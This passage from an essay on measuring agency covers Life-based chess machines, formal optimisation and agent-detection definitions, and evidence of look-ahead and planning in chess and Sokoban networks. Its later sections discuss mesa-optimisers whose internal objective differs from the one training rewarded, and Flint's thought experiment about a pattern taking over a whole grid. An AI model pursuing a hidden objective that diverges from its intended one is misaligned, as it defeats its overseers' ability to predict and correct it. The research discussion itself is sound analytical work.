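The method can find structure that is hard to see by eye. An automaton called rule 18 looks random, but in most places every other cell is off. In some places, the off cells switch from even positions to odd ones. The filter removes everything except these breaks, revealing that they move at random and disappear in pairs when they meet.

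Rule 18 also shows the limits of the idea. Its wandering breaks are as much a product of the automaton as the signals in the evolved rule, but they don't perform a task that anyone has set. We need to know the task to call a collision between signals a decision about density. Similarly, an analyst who knew nothing about chess might find that the Life machine builds structures in its memory, scores them and keeps the best, but would need the rules of chess to recognise those structures as positions.

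### Chess without a central player

Chess pieces, like cells, can play the game with a narrow view of the board. Kofman, Campitelli and Levin, in *Chess as a Model of Collective Intelligence* (2025), replaced the player with the pieces. Each piece has information about the squares within a certain distance of it, and passes on where it has detected the enemy king and the most valuable enemy piece. Its only memory of earlier moves is two counters, for how long ago it last moved and last made a capture, and it does not plan ahead.

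In one version, each piece scores its possible moves using 13 numbers, such as the weights given to safety and to approaching the enemy king. The piece with the highest-scoring move then moves. An evolutionary process adjusted the numbers over many games against Stockfish, a strong chess program handicapped to play its second- or third-best move. The pieces reached an Elo rating of about 1050, the level of a human novice, and selected moves about seven times as fast as Stockfish searching to a depth of eight.

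A machine can play passable chess without a deep search or a central planner, so we can't infer either from passable moves. An observer might well say that Black is organising an attack on the king, when each piece just scores higher for moving closer to it.

The program in the study still searches one move deep, though. It generates the legal moves, scores their results locally, and compares the scores across the whole team. The intervention test would show this, because raising the score of one knight move would make the knight move instead of the rook. The program stores no reply to that move, so no change could reveal one.

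### The queen that comes out early

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to chase that queen around the board, but that rule was not written anywhere in the program. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett argued that a good rule of thought need not be explicitly represented, just as the principles of aerodynamics need not be explicitly represented in the design of a bird's wing.

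The philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) shows in *Inexplicit Information* that several different programs could produce a tendency to bring the queen out early. One might have a rule to bring out its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances, which usually arise early. The machine would then store the goal of moving the queen during play, so the tendency would be explicit after all.

The tendency to bring the queen out early might also come from the order in which the program does things. Suppose it considers its weakest pieces first and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If it gives high scores only to aggressive moves, and few opening moves are aggressive, it will turn to the queen too soon. Cummins compares this to a repair program that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When the program is checking the capacitors, the information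 that the power supply works is implicit in the stage it has reached, even if no word in memory records it.

The cause might also lie partly outside the machine. A program could have poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents could exploit this so that only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins compares this to directions to his house that list only when to turn left or right. They lead there because of how the streets run, but nobody could work out the address from the directions alone. He considers it misleading to say that such a program thinks it should bring its queen out, since the goal is really the opponent's.

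Interventions can tell these cases apart. If the goal is stored, changing one word will keep the queen at home. If the order in which the machine considers moves is responsible, there is no such word, but lowering the reward for aggression will have the same effect. If good opponents draw the queen out, the queen will stay at home against weak ones even though nothing in the machine has changed. Dennett's machine plays only itself and may not be good enough to exploit its own weakness, so it might never show this last tendency.

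Cummins also distinguishes executing a rule from representing it. A program may contain the instruction to bring the queen out early, but he denies that the machine therefore believes it should do so. A rubber band that stretches when pulled has no belief about stretching. If the program is stored as text in memory, as it would be on the Lisp machine, the interpreter that runs the program uses that text as data, but the chess program itself can't use it as a premise or check it against evidence.

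The positions and their scores, 3 and 2, are explicit in the search because the machine stores them and uses them to choose a move. The program also executes the minimax principle, though the principle may not appear anywhere the program can consult. The goal of winning is less explicit than the positions and scores. In a program like Shannon's, it is spread over the whole scoring formula, and changing a queen's value from 9 to −9 would produce a player that tried to give its queen away.

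### Who can accept that the search is real

Dennett can accept that the search is a real feature of the system, provided that he relies on the design stance and on evidence from interventions. Successfully predicting good moves isn't enough to show that the system searches, because the table machine makes the same moves without searching.

A reductionist can also accept that the search is a real feature of the system. If two machines make the same moves, one by searching and the other by using a table, their cells must differ, so the cells are enough to tell them apart. The reductionist will add that "search" is only a name for a very long series of cell states, and may still use the exclusion argument to deny that the search causes the move. But the name applies only to the machine that searches, regardless of how an observer describes it.

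Searle could agree that changing certain parts of the machine changes the move, but deny that those parts hold positions or scores until somebody interprets them. Still, relabelling the parts doesn't remove the difference between the search program and the table machine. If an observer swaps the labels 0 and 1, the search program in the rook ending still goes through 46 intermediate arrangements before it moves, while the table machine goes through none.

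A strict form of behaviourism cannot accommodate the search, because it holds that playing chess consists only of the moves a system makes and would make in other positions. On that view, the two machines do the same thing, and the 46 positions are irrelevant.

Haugeland and the enactive theorists have no reason to deny that the search for a move is a real feature of the system, because a program can compare 3 with 2 and act on the result whether or not winning matters to it.

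## Measures of agency applied to the Life chess machine

There is no agreed test for whether winning matters to a machine. Some researchers, several of them concerned with AI safety, have therefore looked for signs of agency that an observer can measure without answering that question. One approach is to disturb a system and see whether it still reaches the same outcome.

### Optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley is a simple example, because it rolls to the bottom even if somebody knocks it sideways. A satellite is not an optimising system, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and it does not return to the old one.

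Few computer programs behave like the ball, but one that works out the square root of 2 does. It starts with an estimate, x, and repeatedly adjusts it to make (x² − 2)² smaller:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

Starting from 1, the estimate moves to 1.004 and then rises slowly to 1.414. If somebody overwrites it with 3 while the program is running, the next value is 2.916, and the estimate then falls back to 1.414. A negative number would be outside this basin and would send the program to −1.414 instead.

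The chess machine recovers from some changes in the same way. Suppose that it is playing White, with its king on b6 and its rook on h1, and that Black's king is on b8. Black is to move and has two choices:

```
king to a8:   White plays rook to h8, checkmate
king to c8:   White plays rook to d1
              Black has only king to b8
              White plays rook to d8, checkmate
```

A program that looks three moves ahead finds a win whether Black's king moves to a8 or c8. A machine replaying a recorded game in which the king went to a8 would move its rook to h8 in either case, which would let a king on c8 escape to d7. Robustness therefore distinguishes the chess program from a recording, but not from a complete lookup table, which would also win against both replies.

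The machine is much less robust to changes inside its search. In the earlier test, an altered score made it switch from A to B, and nothing in the program corrected that score. The machine recovers from a change to the board only because it starts a new search every turn.

Self-play makes Flint's approach harder to apply, because Flint looks at whole systems without first dividing them into an optimiser and the part it acts on. A machine that plays both sides has no tendency as a whole to make White win, since a change to the board can make Black win instead. From a level position, it reliably reaches only a finished game, which is a very broad target. To find a narrower target, we have to start from positions that one side is already winning, or treat the two players as separate systems.

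Flint also counts a growing tree as an optimising system, but not as a goal-directed agent. So even if the chess machine is an optimising system, agency may require something more.

### Robustness and retargetability

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar turned two of Flint's measures into definitions for Life in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*. They represent the system under test as a finite pattern, p, and its surroundings as another pattern, c, which they call a context. Placing p in c means overwriting part of c with p and a border one cell wide. If c(p) is the resulting grid, P is a set of target grids and C is a set of contexts, then:

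p is robust for P within C if, for every c in C, there is some n ≥ 0 such that stepⁿ(c(p)) is in P

Here stepⁿ means applying the rule of Life for n generations. For example, let p be an eater and let C be the set of all grids containing only gliders that the eater can absorb. The eater is robust for the target "the eater alone on the grid", because every run ends that way.

The result can depend heavily on what C contains. A block, the motionless square of four cells, repairs itself in one generation if any one of its cells goes off. But a single extra cell beside it destroys it:

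```
 0      1      2      3      4

...    .#.    .#.    .#.    ...
###    #.#    #.#    .#.    ...
##.    #.#    ...    ...    ...
```

The definition also makes some patterns robust for trivial reasons. If P contains every grid with p on it, any pattern succeeds at generation 0. If C contains only grids with a lone cell far away, any stable pattern will outlast the disturbance, because the lone cell dies by itself. Krakovna and Kumar at first classed even the empty grid as an optimising system for this reason, but later withdrew the example. They say a system looks more like an optimiser when C is larger and P is smaller, but they have not found a clearly correct way to measure either size.

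The other measure, retargetability, is about how easily a system could pursue a different goal:

p is retargetable for a set of goals G if there is a set of contexts C such that, for every goal Pᵢ in G, some small change turns p into a pattern pᵢ that is robust for Pᵢ within C

Rotating a glider gun makes it send gliders into a different quarter of the grid. Changing the input on a Turing machine's tape makes it produce a different output. This suggests a tension between the two measures, since a machine that somebody can easily redirect can also be redirected by accident.

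### Robust at chess and fragile in Life

To apply the first definition to the chess machine, let P be the grids in which White has given checkmate. Let C contain only contexts that leave the machine undisturbed and supply various legal replies by Black. If the program plays well enough and starts from a winning position, it is robust for P within C.

If the contexts also include one in which a glider is heading for the processor, the machine probably breaks down there, so it is no longer robust. Eaters could protect it from some gliders, but the Lisp machine is more than four million cells wide. Even with an eater design that covers four neighbouring lanes, it would need over a million eaters along each side.

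This fragility doesn't rule out the machine being an agent. A human player is an agent who can respond to any legal move but can still be killed by a bullet. The definition gives a definite answer for each set of disturbances, but someone has to decide which disturbances matter.

Retargeting the program takes one extra instruction, which reverses the sign of every score so that the program prefers to lose. The effect is not always visible at once. In the small tree, the scores become −3 and −5 after A, and −2 and −9 after B:

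max { min(−3, −5), min(−2, −9) } = max { −5, −9 } = −5

The reversed program still plays A, because minimax assumes that the opponent wants the opposite result and would answer B with the reply now worth −9. If that reply had originally been worth 4 instead of 9, the original program would still have played A, but the reversed one would have played B. A single move may therefore not reveal that the goal has been reversed, although a whole game against a normal opponent soon would.

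The rook ending can't be the context for both goals because Black's lone king can never give checkmate. The test needs positions where either side could still lose.

Retargetability can also distinguish searching from using a table. To reverse the goal of the rook-ending table, somebody would have to replace a large share of its 81,920 stored moves. This change is large if we count altered cells, but small if we measure the length of its shortest description, because a short program could compute the new table from the rules of chess. Krakovna and Kumar list both measures as options, so whether the table counts as retargetable depends on which one we choose.

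### Could a small pattern take over the grid?

Flint later asked how far the influence of a pattern in Life could spread. In Flint's example, the grid is 10^30 by 10^30 cells. A builder chooses the starting state of one corner, 10^20 by 10^20 cells, without seeing the other cells in advance, which each start on or off at random. Can the builder arrange the corner so that the whole grid looks like a giant smiley face after 10^60 generations?

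Flint called this the control question. The corner covers only one part in 10^20 of the grid. But there is plenty of time, since a signal moving at Life's top speed could cross the grid in 10^30 generations.

The answer to the question as stated is no, because the random part might happen to contain a copy of the builder's corner in the opposite corner, rotated by 180 degrees, with nothing in between. The grid would then always look the same upside down, so it could never become a smiley face. Flint therefore required the pattern to work for nearly all random starts instead of every one. Large rivals are extremely rare. A random grid with 10^60 cells can be expected to contain any particular pattern of up to about log₂(10^60) ≈ 199 cells, which is enough for a 14 by 14 box but far too few for a computer.

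The picture also has to be simple, and the result needs only to resemble it. The corner has 2^(10^40) possible starting states and the whole grid has 2^(10^60), so most pictures are unreachable for any given random start. Some arrangements of cells cannot arise from any earlier generation.

Flint proposed that any pattern able to do this would have to perceive, think and act in ways we would recognise as an AI's. It would have to detect the debris around it, deal with it and keep itself intact while it spread.

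A strong objection is that the builder would need intelligence but the pattern might not. Random cells in Life soon settle into ash, a scattering of small stable or blinking patterns that is statistically much the same everywhere. If one procedure can clear a patch of ash, a machine could repeat it across the grid and then draw the face from stored instructions, without having to choose its moves as a chess player does. Flint's hypothesis would be more plausible if the pattern also had to discover the rule of its world or deal with obstacles that its builder could not have foreseen.

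Life hobbyists have worked on whether any procedure can clear ash. One tried firing gliders slowly along twenty neighbouring lanes, hoping that each collision would remove more debris than it made, but the ash grew towards the guns like a stalagmite. In *Life inside the game of life*, a thread on a hobbyists' forum, a contributor predicted that no cleaning reaction would work because the objects in ash are too varied, and repeated explosions would keep forcing the reaction to start again.

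About a year after Flint posed the question, Dave Greene, co-author of the textbook *Conway's Game of Life*, reported significant progress. He thought a workable cleaner looked much more likely than before, though it would not be foolproof. The rule of Life helps because different grids can lead to the same next generation, so disorder can disappear.

Debris from the random region would wreck Dennett's chess machine almost immediately, so it would fail Flint's test. But the test measures how far a pattern's influence can spread, and someone who only ever plays chess is still an agent, even if the games affect very little of the world.

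### Agent or device?

Another approach asks which kind of description predicts a system best. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's stances into a calculation. A device description says what the system does in response to each input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. The calculation starts with even odds between the two and updates them on the system's behaviour:

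P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agent descriptions considered, and M_d is the probability averaged over the device descriptions. Orseau and colleagues tested these measures on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The scores below are negative logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower score means a higher probability, and each point of difference multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring kind of description by about 2.7.

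| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went round in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

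The direct route to the balloon favours the agent description by more than 900 to 1. The instruction "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the wall-follower's path much better than a desire to avoid walls does.

"It wants to win" is a very short description of a chess player. Orseau and colleagues make this point about a neural network from the Go program AlphaGo. The network can choose good moves without search. Its goal is easy to state, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers. A chess lookup table would count as an agent for the same reason.

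But the verdict on the Life chess machine could change if we watched it long enough. Suppose the goal narrows each move to three equally likely options, which was roughly Dennett's estimate, while the program predicts every move exactly. The agent description then needs about 1.6 bits per move to record which option the machine played. If the program takes 10,000 more bits to write down than the rules and the goal, the agent description is shorter at first, but after about 6,300 moves, or some 80 long games, the device description becomes shorter. A more detailed account of the machine's goals and habits could delay this.

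Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective. It measures how much sense it makes for a particular observer to call the system an agent, given what that observer knows. This avoids the strange conclusion that the machine stopped being an agent because somebody had watched it play 80 games.

### Would it act differently in a different world?

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is well suited to stopping the water, but nobody would call it an agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a test based only on what a system does may be unable to exclude such accidents. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

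Their example of an agent is a mouse standing on the middle one of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but because of some ice it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. The chance of reaching the cheese by choosing right is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the cheese is usually on the left, the same choice succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. The mouse will also switch if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way. Kenton and colleagues represent these facts about the world and the mouse's decision rule as extra variables called mechanisms. Their algorithm intervenes on each mechanism in turn. If changing how actions lead to outcomes changes a decision rule, that is evidence of an agent.

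A thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the device on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by trial and error, whose behaviour stops adapting once training ends.

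The test's implications for the Life chess machine depend on how its program is written. The machine must work out the results of moves both when it searches and when it updates the real board. Suppose a rule change makes the reply worth 2 illegal, so that B is now worth 9. If one routine does both jobs, changing it also changes the search, and the program switches to B. If the routines are separate and we change only the one for the real board, the search still includes the old reply, and the program plays A. The lookup table plays A in either case.

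So a minor decision about software could determine whether the machine passes. Kenton and colleagues require the system to have some way of finding out about the change, and the shared routine provides one.

The choice of variables can also affect the result. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning system in which one part, the critic, estimates the value of each action and another, the actor, uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed model of the system contains two agents, while a coarser but still accurate model contains one. The self-playing chess machine could likewise count as one agent or two. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the algorithm finds an agent in a model with mechanism variables but not in essentially the same model without them.

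### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

These difficulties may have a common source. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one must make some choices, which they call a reference frame, before one can say whether a system is an agent. They start from the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues but split normativity into having a goal and adapting behaviour to reach it, making four conditions in total.

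They argue that each condition involves a choice. We could draw the boundary of a person holding a stick at the hand or at the tip of the stick. Whether an action starts inside a system depends on which causal variables we use, as it did for the mouse. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal. Any behaviour is also consistent with valuing all outcomes equally, since every action is then as good as any other. And a fixed program adapts if adapting means responding differently to different inputs, but not if it means changing how it responds to the same input.

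Applied to the Life chess machine, the choices look like this:

| Condition | A choice that favours agency | A choice that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The stored board is outside the player, so the player has something to act on | The board is part of the machine, so self-play leaves nothing outside |
| Source of action | The variables are scores and moves, so comparing scores causes the move | The variables are cells, so one state of the grid causes the next |
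| Goal | A goal is whatever predicts the moves briefly | A goal must be something whose failure harms the machine |
| Adaptation | The program answers different positions differently | The program itself never changes |

This explains well why the tests disagree. But Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which does not follow from somebody having to make them. There can be good reasons to prefer one frame to another. For example, Kenton and colleagues advise using only variables that somebody could measure and change independently. The chess machine's scores meet this standard, but the chess labels attached to the R-pentomino do not. Once we have chosen a frame, we cannot also choose whether the machine passes. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof of their claim, and that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

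One way to resist their conclusion is to calculate the boundary. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) looks for patterns across space and time in which every part makes all the other parts more probable. Because the method considers a pattern's whole history at once, it is meant to handle cases such as colliding gliders, where it is hard to say which glider, if any, has survived. But a soap bubble also qualifies, so being such a pattern cannot be enough for agency. Biehl also defines action and perception, but not the pursuit of goals. He tried the method on systems with only two variables, and the calculations become unmanageable for large systems without drastic approximations.

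### Moving patterns that nobody programmed

The Life chess machine is robust only while its surroundings stay empty. In *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, Gautier Hamon and colleagues instead looked for patterns that contain no program but could survive in a cluttered world. They used Lenia, a family of automata related to Life in which a cell's state can be any value between 0 and 1 and changes gradually.

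The search program adjusted both the automaton's rule and the starting pattern. It picked a target position slightly farther than earlier patterns had reached, then made many small adjustments until a compact pattern arrived there in time. It then chose a more distant target. Half of the grid contained randomly placed obstacles, so patterns that travelled far enough also had to survive collisions.

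Ten runs produced 1,600 combinations of rule and starting pattern. Of these, 486 produced a pattern that held together and kept moving, and 261 of those patterns survived more than 95% of the obstacle tests. A random search using the same amount of computation tried 117,000 combinations and found only 30 moving patterns, of which 20 were as robust.

The best patterns also coped with conditions that were not part of the search. They nearly always survived on grids with up to 48 obstacles, and they survived when cells updated at different times, but fast-moving obstacles often destroyed them. They could sense an obstacle only when it deformed them. They then recovered their shape and often changed direction, although no central part computed the new direction. Hamon and colleagues call them sensorimotor agents.

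These patterns do better than the chess machine on Flint's measure of robustness, at least against physical disturbances. But they don't compare possible routes, and the target position existed only in the search program, so they store no goal that anyone could reverse. They get the same result as the thermostat on Kenton and colleagues' test. If somebody changed the obstacles so that turning away no longer helped, a finished pattern would keep turning away, while the search program could look for a new pattern.

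## What the argument implies for chess networks and language models

The builder of the Life chess machine knows which cells hold the value of B, because the builder put them there, but nobody starts with such knowledge about a neural network. A network is a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into the next. The operations use millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes a little at a time in whatever direction improves the results. The people who train the network choose the task and the layout of the layers, but they don't write an instruction to compare moves. If the network then plays good chess, researchers have to find out whether it searches.

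### Optimisers and their products

Under one influential definition, whether a network is an optimiser depends on how it works internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. By this definition, a minimax program is an optimiser and the rook-ending table is not, although they play the same moves.

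Training is a search too, since it looks for weights that score well. If it produces a network that also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser. They distinguish the base objective, which training uses to select the network, from the mesa-objective, which the network's own search uses. The two can differ. Suppose that training rewards a network for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. A network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will score equally well. They will behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and a red object.

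An observer who infers the network's goal from its behaviour has identified a third kind of objective, the behavioural objective. Even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap. Dennett's intentional stance yields behavioural objectives, but a claim about a mesa-objective belongs to the design stance and needs evidence about the system's internal workings.

The definition is demanding because, while a program like Shannon's contains its scoring formula as a set of instructions, a network's objective might be spread over millions of weights. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, though they admit it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Most of the evidence since then concerns the first half of the definition, whether the system does anything like a search.

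### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on the evaluations of the chess program Stockfish and reported grandmaster-level play without a search program around it. The network might have condensed an enormous number of positions into rules of thumb, or its layers might perform some search themselves. As with the rook ending, the strength of the moves is not enough to tell which.

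In the same year, Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the internal workings of Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The full engine combines its network with a tree search that programmers wrote, but Jenner's team studied the network alone. The network takes in a position and, after one pass through 15 layers, gives every legal move a probability. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so an experimenter can change the numbers for one square at a time.

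The team used about 22,000 puzzles that Leela solves but that are hard for a weaker network. In each, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third move. The team ran Leela on each puzzle and again on a slightly altered board where the first move no longer works. They then copied the numbers for a single square from the second run into the first. Doing this for the square where the third move would land reduced the probability of the correct first move much more than doing it for most other squares, although no piece had moved there yet.

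They also found that one component, called an attention head, passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's. A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 links between squares, and cutting only the link between these two had a disproportionately large effect. Like the test that changed a stored 2 to a 4, these experiments show that the choice of move depends on something inside the system that stands for a later move.

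Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied longer lines of play. Probes, small programs trained to read information out of a network's numbers, could decode where the fifth and seventh moves would land. Accuracy fell for later moves and was low for the seventh, though still better than with a network of random weights. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, each leading to its own third move. Interfering with the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as a system weighing two plans against each other would.

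The evidence that the network plans is weakest for the opponent's replies. Minimax depends on these replies, and B is worth only 2 because the opponent would pick the reply that leads to 2. Cruz found no group of puzzles in which a reply to a square that no other move used had a significant direct effect on the network's choice, although probes could decode some information about replies. The link found by Jenner's team also mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less when every move went to a different square. A program that generates positions treats all these cases alike. Cruz concedes that the results can't settle whether the network plans or does sophisticated pattern matching.

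Timing doesn't help either, because the network does the same amount of arithmetic for every position. So there is good evidence that Leela's network looks ahead along a few lines, but none yet that it generates positions, scores them and compares the scores. It is at best a doubtful case of an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

### Solutions that the final layers discard

A mechanism for looking ahead may exist and still not determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, took the numbers from each layer of Leela's network and fed them straight to the part that outputs moves, skipping the layers in between. This turns every depth into a chess player whose strength can be measured by playing the others:

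| Layers used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, only the encoded position | 351 |
| First 6 | 993 |
| First 11 | 1082 |
| First 14 | 1670 |
| All 15 | 2268 |

The last layers add most of the network's strength, but in many puzzles an earlier layer ranked the winning move first and the full network played something else. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them, nearly half of which ended in checkmate, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

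Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles to check whether a failure of look-ahead explained them. The results had the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. In 61.6% of these puzzles, cutting the one special link affected the winning move more than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together. In one position, cutting that link reduced the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes could still read out the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

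A learned preference for safety seems to override the winning move. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the numbers in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved. The researchers don't yet know how the network implements the preference.

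One could object that the network makes no error here and is correctly following a cautious procedure, which raises the old problem of which steps count as mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues appeal to the training process. They ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the winning move 93.1% of its weight on average. The quiet move is therefore a mistake by the standard that shaped the network. This resembles Piccinini's appeal to function, and it also makes the answer depend on the system's history.

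In the Life chess machine, the program alone determines the move. A researcher who finds look-ahead in a network has found only one of the influences on its output.

### Planning in Sokoban

There is clearer evidence of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a recurrent network, which carries numbers from one step to the next and so can keep working on a problem while it plays. They found numbers inside it that represent a plan, influence its actions, and predict them about 50 steps ahead.

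The plan grows longer and better over the first few steps of a level. At the start, the network sometimes moves in circles, which gives it extra steps of computation before it commits to a push. Taufeeque and colleagues show that training encourages this circling. They also extended the network to puzzles much larger than any in its training. A stored list of moves would not improve with extra time or carry over to larger puzzles, so these results are stronger evidence against a lookup table than anything found in Leela.

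In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues reported planning in a Sokoban network, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* described planning in terms of channels for paths and kernels that extend a plan. A kernel is a small block of weights that a network applies identically at every position on a grid, much as Life applies one rule to every cell.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Each of these studies tests for one or two features of search. Causal abstraction is a general method for testing whether a network implements a whole algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables, proposes which part of the network corresponds to each variable, and checks whether changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable.

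For a network that chooses between moves A and B, the algorithm might have two inner variables, the value of A and the value of B. Take the small tree described earlier and a second tree with replies worth 7 and 8 after A, and 4 and 6 after B. The researcher runs the network on both, then runs it on the first again while copying in, from the second, whatever supposedly holds the value of B:

| Run | Value of A | Value of B | Move |
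|---|---|---|---|
| First tree | 3 | 2 | A |
| Second tree | 7 | 4 | A |
| First tree, with B's value from the second | 3 | 4 | B |

Both trees lead to A on their own, so if combining them makes the network play B, the network can't have copied its answer from either run. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network does what the algorithm predicts.

It is hard to find the part of a network that holds the value of B. In the Life chess machine, that part is one word of memory, but a network may spread a quantity over many neurons that also contribute to other quantities. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's numbers into a new list in which one block is supposed to be the value of B. They swap that block and convert the list back. They can use a computer to train the map so that the swaps produce the expected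 results.

### A match for any algorithm

How complicated may the map be? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit, any network that performs a task matches any algorithm for that task. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer has some setting that produces each possible output;
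- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network gives the correct answers.

The theorem covers swaps of values that some input could produce. Roughly, it works because each layer still contains all the information about the input. A complicated enough map can therefore compute the values of the algorithm's variables from the layer and, after a swap, set the layer to a state that produces the required answer. A network that had only memorised its chess moves would then match a minimax program that chooses the same moves.

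This is close to Putnam's construction, except that the map replaces the labels. It is harder to dismiss because the interventions give the right results. But it still fails Chalmers's requirement of separate regions, because the separate blocks exist only in the new list that the map produces.

The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models of four sizes on a simple task. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they mapped onto the models has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet a flexible map reached 100% accuracy on models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complicated map was almost perfectly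 accurate from the start.

The theorem proves only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. This limitation does little to weaken the argument, because the experiments measured accuracy on examples the map had not seen in training.

### Restricting the map

The usual restriction is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate and mix a layer's numbers but can't perform complicated calculations on them. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear map will miss any quantity the network stores in a non-linear way, but once more flexible maps are allowed, there is no principled limit on how complex they can be.

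How serious the problem is depends on how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear representations, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. It also notes that the choice of map is tied to which interventions may count as evidence for an implementation.

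Others have proposed tighter conditions:

- *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps with a bound on their size, so that they can't amplify a faint signal.
- *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even an exact match doesn't tell us where in the network a variable is. Its formal framework includes a stricter relation that divides the network's variables into separate blocks, with each block assigned to one variable of the algorithm or to none.

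The second condition is close to what Chalmers asked for.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can find spurious variables, by linking features that have no causal connection in the network so that together they imitate the variable the researcher was looking for. With a somewhat more flexible map, researchers could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends flexible maps where simple ones fail, provided that researchers test them on challenging tasks.

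By Millhouse's criterion, a map as complex as a chess program would not be evidence that the network contains such a program. A rough way to apply the criterion is to try the same map on a network with random weights. Cruz compared probes with random networks, as did Sandmann and colleagues. Their other experiments barely depend on a map, because copying the numbers for one square or cutting one link uses parts the network already has. The triviality result therefore doesn't undermine the evidence for look-ahead in Leela, but anyone claiming that Leela runs minimax would have to answer it.

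### How far down can an explanation go?

The people who run a network can inspect everything at its bottom level, just as one can inspect every cell of a Life grid. They can print out each weight and repeat each multiplication. But they lack an intermediate-level account of what the parts do and how they combine.

For years, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic aimed to give such an account by breaking networks into understandable components and describing how they interact. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months and on describing models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic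 Vision for Interpretability*.

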